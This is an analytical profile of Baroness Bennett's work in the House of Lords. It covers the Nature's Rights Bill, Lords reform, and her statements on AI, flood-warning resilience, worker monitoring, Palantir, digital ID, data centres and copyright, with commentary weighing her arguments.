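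The most radical part of the Bill is its ranking of rights, set out in Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *UK National Rights of Nature Law*. Nature's rights come first, human rights operate within them, and economic, corporate and property rights have to fit within both. At present, a council considering a large chicken farm beside the Wye can weigh the damage to the river against the jobs. Under the Bill, it would presumably have to establish that the farm was compatible with the river's rights before considering the jobs.

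The Bill would also give individuals, businesses and public bodies a duty of care towards nature, and require a Rights Impact Assessment for activities with significant environmental effects. A Nature Guardianship Council would oversee these measures and resolve disputes, with a Nature's Rights Tribunal as the last resort. Bioregional Councils would apply the law locally. Recognising nature as a legal subject would not in itself transfer ownership of land, create a right of public access or make nature liable for a flood.

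In Westminster Brief's *Nature's Rights Bill* (2026), Bennett began her case for the Bill by arguing that existing environmental laws have failed. By 2019, 176 countries had framework laws on the environment and 150 had put environmental protection or the right to a healthy environment in their constitutions, yet the destruction continued. She concluded that these laws fail because they rest on the principle that nature is a resource. She traced the alternative to Christopher Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), which pointed out that the law had once denied full recognition to women and slaves, and proposed extending rights to forests, oceans and rivers. By 2021, 17 countries had 185 legal provisions recognising rights of nature, including an article in Ecuador's constitution.

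The newer rights-of-nature provisions are open to the same complaint. Bennett judged ordinary environmental laws by the state of nature, but for rights of nature she told the House how many provisions there were, not whether they had worked. Ecuador's article dates from 2008, long enough ago to look for results. The old laws may also have failed because governments did not enforce them, in which case rights for nature could fail in the same way.

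According to ENDS Report, an environmental policy publication, the Conservative Lord Frost objected that the Bill would require everyone "to pay obeisance to nature and its rights", which he called a "pagan vision". Humanize's *“Nature’s Rights” Bill Presented in U.K. Parliament* (2026), by a US critic of the nature rights movement, called the Bill as radical as it is long. Bennett denied that the Bill covertly introduces religion and said that it is based on Earth systems science. Science can show that people depend on nature, but that does not settle whose rights should come first.

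Frost and Lord Winston, a Labour peer and fertility specialist, also raised the more practical problem that parts of nature conflict with one another. Winston's example was bacteria that harm people. In *Time to act for nature* (2026), Bennett says she told him that humans are holobionts, communities made up of a host and its microbes, and that we depend on thousands of other species. This is true, but it does not help a judge decide between a patient and harmful bacteria. The Bill provides for bodies to settle such disputes, so much would depend on who sat on them.

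Baroness Smith of Llanfaes and Lord Lebedev supported Bennett, and Baroness Smith compared the Bill to a Welsh law on the well-being of future generations. Baroness Hayman of Ullock, replying for the government, which does not support the Bill, praised the effort behind it but defended the existing approach. But she said that the UK was "open in principle" to a new international instrument. Bennett found this encouraging, because the previous government had vehemently opposed a UN motion that mentioned rights of nature. However, the ENDS headline described the right in question as a human one. A human right to a healthy environment would still protect nature for the sake of people, the approach the Bill is meant to replace.

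The Bill passed its second reading on 3 July 2026. This is weak evidence of support, because the Lords normally lets private member's bills through this stage without a vote. A Commons motion on the subject, UK Parliament's *Nature rights* (2026), attracted 43 signatures, but MPs rarely debate motions of this type. Next is the committee stage, where peers examine a bill in detail. A list of amendments was published on 28 October, according to UK Parliament's *Nature’s Rights Bill* (2026), and a month later the Bill still seemed to be waiting for this stage. It would then have to pass its remaining stages in the Lords and all its stages in the Commons, and Evans expects it to fail without government support. The Green Party's nature spokesperson, Jonathan Elmer, has called the Bill part of a long-term strategy.

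### Two books and an elected chamber

Bennett has published two books while in the Lords. In *Change Everything* (2024), she argues that people can contribute to society in many ways besides paid work, and that Green politics, unlike other politics, does not expect everyone to find their place through a job. This argument is also part of the case for the basic income in her 2015 manifesto.

*Green Thinking* (2026) is about ideas in science, economics and politics that Bennett thinks we need to unlearn. She mainly criticises the habit, dominant since the 17th century, of treating the world as a machine and studying it by taking it apart. She made the same argument for the Nature's Rights Bill, which she said would end a worldview that falsely separates people, nature and the economy. But she also relies on the older kind of science, since her evidence that British wildlife is still declining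 came from researchers who study it species by species.

Bennett would like to abolish the House of Lords. Her House of Lords reform bill, as she described it for PoliticsHome, would have taken votes away from existing life peers, including Bennett, and let the public elect 292 members by proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote. The bill did not become law.

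As well as criticising the Lords for being unelected, Bennett largely agrees, in her newsletter post *Change Everything No 106* (2026), with the academic Huw Macartney that it protects people who live off assets, often without meaning to. She quotes his finding that ten of the thirteen members of the Lords committee on financial regulation had declared current or recent interests in the industry. In his book, Macartney also writes that when Bennett argued for her party's cap on top pay, she did not challenge the assumption that work is the way out of poverty. She accepts this as fair comment on that speech but says she has challenged the assumption many other times.

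There is a tension in Bennett using an appointed seat to argue that nobody should have one. But she has no vote in the Commons, and giving up her seat would halve the number of Greens in the Lords without making it more democratic. The tension is sharper when she moves a fatal motion, because she is then asking unelected members to block an elected government's decision.

In October 2026 she told Left Foot Forward that she still wanted a fully elected second chamber but would put proportional representation (PR) for the Commons first. She argued that the Lords would be under much stronger moral pressure not to overturn what people had voted for if the Commons were elected by PR, so the composition of the Lords would matter less. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had set up a national commission on electoral reform and ruled out any change before the next election. Bennett called this kicking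 the issue into the long grass, and thought the commission would need at least 18 months and more likely two years. Her party has much to gain from PR, as its 2015 result showed.

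## What she has said in the Lords about AI and data

AI and data are a small part of Bennett's work in the Lords. Of 125 debates and question sessions that Westminster Brief lists for her between 29 October 2025 and 10 September 2026, about nine (roughly 7%) concern AI, data or digital services. Seven of the 125 were on a single bill, the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill. In most of the nine, she asked a minister one question. She gave speeches in only two, a debate on the risks of AI and another on patient data.

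She usually mentions AI while discussing another subject, such as floods or warehouse work. In a September 2023 exchange recorded in Parallel Parliament's *EU Programmes* (2023), she called AI one of the "buzz" areas of science and asked whether the government would really support systems biology, which studies living things as wholes.

### The speech of 8 January 2026

Bennett's fullest statement on AI is a speech of about 450 words, printed in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). She gave it in Grand Committee, which sits outside the main chamber and holds no votes. According to the House of Lords Library, the debate was about how the government would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", after the head of MI5 warned that future systems might evade human control.

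She began with some scepticism about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match human ability across most intellectual tasks. She said there was a great deal of hype about it, and that growing numbers of experts, whom she did not name, thought the approach behind large language models would never get there without at least a physical body. She did not say that AGI was impossible. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from vast quantities of text to predict what comes next. The usual argument for needing a body is that people learn what words mean partly by moving around and handling things, which a system trained on text has never done.

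In a January 2025 question, included in Parallel Parliament's *Digital ID* (2025), Bennett drew on *The AI Mirror* by Shannon Vallor, who holds a chair at the Edinburgh Futures Institute. She told the House that generative AI is neither intelligent nor creative and only reflects what people have already made. She said the risk was stagnation, with existing discrimination built into public and private systems. Lord Vallance, the science minister, agreed that AI could entrench bias. He also said that these were "not yet fully intelligent machines" but could do remarkable things.

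Both of her claims look less secure after the results of late 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March, humans could solve every environment in it and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month. The AI needed no body for either result, and it is hard to call the proof only a reflection of earlier work. But a reasoning test and a proof cover a small part of what people do with their minds. Someone who shares Bennett's view could add that she was talking about a plain language model, not a large team of agents checking its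 own work.

Her subject was resilience, and the rest of the speech does not depend on AGI. She opened with a power cut in Berlin, which she said was not about AI at all. It had struck the previous Saturday, hitting 45,000 households, four hospitals, 74 care homes and 20 schools, and many waited until Wednesday for power to return. She then cited a warning from a think tank, the Council on Geostrategy, that cutting 60 undersea cables, "or a percentage of those", could reduce data flows by 99%.

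The Berlin power failure shows how much a city loses without electricity, but not that AI would make the loss worse. The 99% figure for cables is presumably the share of Britain's international data they carry, though it is less precise as evidence. If so, losing every cable would cut off about that much, but losing a few would not, because operators would send the traffic through the others. Traffic within Britain would mostly continue. The effect on a particular AI service would depend largely on where its computers are. A flood model on a server in Newcastle could keep working if an Atlantic cable were cut, while one running in Virginia might become unreachable.

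### What AI adds to a flood warning

Bennett gave the practical example of Northumberland, where the government was paying the county council to try out a flood prediction service in six catchments (areas of land that each drain into one river) prone to flash floods. The money came through £200 million flood and coastal innovation programmes. She accepted that traditional warning models have a big problem in such places and that AI might solve it. But AI would depend on electricity, data flows and computer systems that nobody had attacked.

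Conventional flood warning also fails without power or a network. Gauges measure rain and river levels and transmit the readings to forecasters, who run a computer model of the river and send out warnings by phone and online. AI could reduce this dependence a little, since a trained model can often produce a forecast with much less computing than a detailed simulation. And if the conventional system gives people beside a fast-rising stream almost no warning, losing the AI system for a night leaves them no worse off than before they had it.

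AI does add some new risks. The council may come to rely on an outside supplier for a model its own staff cannot repair. The model may also keep producing plausible forecasts after a gauge has broken, when a person watching the readings would have noticed. The greatest harm would probably come slowly, as the council learned to trust the service and let the older arrangements lapse. Bennett could also have pointed out that the storm that floods a valley may bring down its power lines, so the flood and the power cut would tend to happen together.

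A fallback would have to work without mains power or internet. It would need battery-powered river gauges that set off a local siren when the water reaches a fixed level, some radios, a paper list of the roads and houses that flood first, and wardens who have practised using all of it. Someone would have to keep paying for this through the years when the AI was working well. Bennett did not propose a fallback or anything else in her speech, and she made no request to the minister, which made it easy for him not to respond to her points.

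She next asked whether the data behind such systems might be "spoiled or polluted", perhaps deliberately. Northumberland was also trying out AI to consider flood risk in planning applications, where she thought a lot of money could be at risk. This is a good example because a developer gains if a site looks drier than it is. But developers already have the same incentive when they hire human consultants to assess a site, so it is fair to compare AI with the assessments councils get now.

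Bennett thought that with enough data the system might also take account of a changing climate. But more records of the old climate will not help much, because forty years of rainfall data contain few downpours of the kind that may become common. The model's developers could add simulated storms or build in the physics of how water moves. Conventional flood estimates also rely on past records, so they have a version of the same problem. Bennett's other examples were changing human behaviour, ageing populations and loss of trust in authority. These greatly affect whether people heed a warning, which no flood forecast can fix, but have little effect on how high the river rises in a given storm.

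Bennett ended by warning against treating a computer's judgment as infallible, or at least as better than human experience on the ground. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and her warning about it is the best-founded part of the speech. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, which she had cited in January 2025, the government used an automated comparison of tax and benefit records to demand money from welfare claimants, many of whom did not owe it.

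Robodebt used simple averaging, so people were trusting computers too much before generative AI arrived. That counts against Bennett's explanation that too many heads of AI programmes regard themselves as superior to other human beings. The case also doesn't settle whom to believe when a model and a local farmer disagree. Local people make mistakes too, and the only way to find out who is more reliable is to compare the two over many floods.

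### Lord Fairfax's debate and the minister's reply

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, the Conservative who opened the debate, was worried instead about superintelligence, AI more intelligent than humans. He called it the most pressing issue facing humanity and thought there might be only five years to act. The campaign group ControlAI helped him with his speech, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. Several other speakers shared his fear.

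Fairfax was worried about machines that are too capable to control, while Bennett was worried about people depending on machines that are less reliable than they look. Both could be right. Her argument would hold even for quite a simple model, and the flood service still needs electricity even if she is wrong about AGI. Some other approach might still produce the systems Fairfax fears, even if she is right about language models. She took no position on his three requests.

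Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), came closest to Bennett's view. According to Parallel Parliament, she warned that AI becomes unsafe when it is embedded in infrastructure that the state "can neither inspect nor exit". She was more concerned about American suppliers than power cuts. Unlike Bennett, she proposed several remedies, including audits carried out in Britain and public contracts that build up British firms.

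Lord Leong replied for the government. His main answer on regulation, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, was that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning that existing regulators would apply existing law to the people using a system. He also said that the AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 advanced models, and that up to £15 million would go to research on keeping AI controllable. He told the committee that some experts believed AGI could arrive by 2030, and that the government was preparing for the possibility of rapid progress. He did not respond to Bennett's points about power cuts, flood warnings or bad data. When he spoke of resilience, he meant secure access to the best models, most of which are American.

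Regulating AI at the point of use would suit Bennett's example fairly well, because whoever issues a flood warning can be held responsible for it, whatever software they used. It would suit Fairfax's example much less, because a company could lose control of a system before anyone had put it to a use that a regulator covers. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether the approach gave developers of general AI a free pass, and Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

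### Monitoring at work

Bennett's most specific proposal on technology is about the surveillance of workers. Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill* records that she called Amazon a "great parasite" at the bill's second reading. She said its warehouse workers had to act like robots, which harmed their health, and that this kind of surveillance was spreading.

She then tabled amendment 323B, which would have given the government 12 months to publish a review of electronic monitoring, particularly of people who work at computers or in warehouses. The text, in UK Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill*, required the review to cover how common monitoring is, how it affects workers' health, how British law compares with other countries' and how it might change. In her speech of 5 June 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Debates between Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle and Lord Holmes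 of Richmond* (2025), she argued that the companies selling these systems are global, as are many of those using them, so Britain should learn from other countries and not tackle the problem by itself. She also said that the time for talk was over, although the amendment would only have required a review, and she called it quite a modest step.

Other peers in the same debate wanted more. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, proposed that every employer using AI should have an officer responsible for it, and that workers should have a right to a human explanation of automated decisions. His Amendment 316 was on the algorithmic allocation of work, in which software decides which worker gets which task or shift. Lord Clement-Jones wanted employers to assess the risks of AI in the workplace, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Employment Rights Bill Probing Amendments* (2025). Bennett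 signed two of Holmes's other amendments, 294 and 298, but her own argument was about monitoring. Allocation and monitoring are related because software can hardly allocate work by speed without measuring how fast each person works.

The minister said the government would work with unions, employers and experts on what AI means for jobs, and would promote best practice against intrusive surveillance and discriminatory algorithms. Westminster Brief's *Employment Rights Bill* records a peer quoting these assurances at a later stage, including one to "Lady Bennett" that ministers were looking into the area and would consult. The assurances gave her some of the substance of the review, but no deadline or duty to publish anything.

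She also tabled a right to disconnect. It would have barred employers from requiring workers to read or answer messages outside working hours, except in emergencies or when the workers were on paid standby, and would have allowed workers to complain to an employment tribunal.

### Palantir, patients and digital ID

On 29 June 2026 the Lords questioned a minister about Palantir, an American company that supplies data systems to the armed forces and the NHS. The Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti asked how public data could be safe with a company she called credibly implicated in human rights violations. Bennett asked whether the government had considered a "fit and proper person" test for the owners and managers of firms with public IT contracts, particularly on their respect for human rights and the rule of law. She said that without such a test the contracts would not be worth the paper they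 were written on.

The minister replied that such a process already existed and that the people running Palantir's contracts had passed it. According to Westminster Brief's *Palantir* (2026), he said the process looks at criminal records, money and threats to security. He did not mention human rights, which Bennett had asked about. He also stressed that the contracts were with Palantir UK, but this does not answer a question about owners, because Palantir UK is owned by its American parent company.

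Bennett's proposed test of a company's owners would have little force without a second supplier. The Ministry of Defence had given Palantir a £240 million contract without competition because, officials told the minister, no other company could do the work. If Palantir's owners had failed the test, the ministry would have had to waive it or go without the work. The minister said the government was looking at other companies for the future. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a Commons committee that examined the government's digital plans, also wanted less dependence on firms like Palantir and more support for British alternatives, Local Government Lawyer reported.

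Bennett had also taken part in an exchange on NHS software in March. The minister credited the platform that Palantir supplies with nearly 100,000 extra operations and referred to the "rigorous contract due diligence" behind such agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). The extra operations are a reason to want a platform of this kind, but they are little help in deciding who should own the company that runs it.

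On 10 September 2026 Bennett spoke in a debate on the use of patient data in research. The House of Lords Library had explained beforehand that NHS records are valuable because they cover a large and varied population over decades, but that researchers face delays and fragmented systems, and patients need to trust that their data are secure. Bennett, just back from a congress in Lisbon on the links between human, animal and environmental health, began with the social determinants of health, which are conditions such as housing and income that affect who falls ill. These matter here because a medical record may show a child's asthma but not the damp in the bedroom. Linking health records to housing or income data would fill that gap, but it would also make each patient easier to identify.

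Her best question on data was probably about digital ID, in October 2025. The government was proposing a digital ID, which people would first use to prove their right to work. Bennett cited a Computer Weekly report on the eVisa, the online record of a migrant's right to be in Britain. One doctor, who had lived in the country for 20 years, could not travel to a medical conference because the system had failed to link identity documents to a visa account. A woman had taken a month off work with stress because the Home Office computer could not match her name, although it was the same on all her documents. Bennett asked why anyone should expect the new scheme to be different.

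Lord Vallance admitted that the digital ID system would not be error-free and pointed to Estonia, where he said people would think Britain mad not to have one already. Estonia's example shows that a country can make such a system work, but Bennett's question was closer to whether the Home Office could. In March 2026 she welcomed one part of the plans, a commitment to involve the public through deliberative democracy.

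### Data centres and copyright

Bennett raised data centres on 8 June 2026, during questions about water supply failures in south-east England. She said that 84% of proposed UK data centres were in areas that were already water-stressed or would be by 2040, and that they would probably raise household water bills. She asked the minister to agree that companies should not build data centres where there was not enough water.

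The 84% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. It combines places that are short of water now with places that may be short in fourteen years, and together these cover much of southern and eastern England. If most new houses and factories are going to the same areas, data centres are not unusual. Data centres also differ widely in how they cool their machines. Some evaporate water and others recirculate it, so a limit on how much each site may draw would deal with the problem more directly than a ban by location.

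Three months earlier, in an exchange on energy markets, she had brought up a Guardian investigation that found "phantom investments" among the government's AI announcements.

On copyright, she told the House in February 2025 that big technology companies had already stolen large amounts of creative work, and that the government would have reacted differently if they had stolen cash or gold. She suggested a universal basic income for the creative sector as compensation. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, called this helpful and said she hoped Bennett had sent it to the consultation. The idea extends her party's long-standing policy of a basic income, but it is an awkward remedy for theft. Taxpayers would be compensating the victims unless the companies paid for it through a levy, and a novelist whose books had trained a dozen models would get the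 same as one whose books had trained none.

Her other contributions have been brief. In May 2025 she asked for British schools to teach more critical thinking, following Finland's example, so that pupils would be more sceptical of what they read online. The minister broadly agreed. In January 2026, when the Lords discussed sexual deepfakes on the social network X, she cited an American official's warning that nothing was off the table if Britain banned the site, and called the remarks clearly threatening.

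She has also put written questions to the government. In one, listed on Parallel Parliament, she asked about an article in Nature on the dangers to science of relying too much on AI modelling. The government replied that it was spending £4 million on research into how AI affects science. In another, she asked about "life recorders", AI devices that record their users' daily lives, and the government replied that existing data protection law covers them.

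Facial recognition has mainly been Jenny Jones's subject. In *My debate on Peaceful Protests* (Jones, 2024), she says she introduced what she thinks was the first debate on it in Parliament. She raised it again in July 2025, asking ministers in what other area of public-facing policing the police make up their own rules (*Police*, Jones, 2025).
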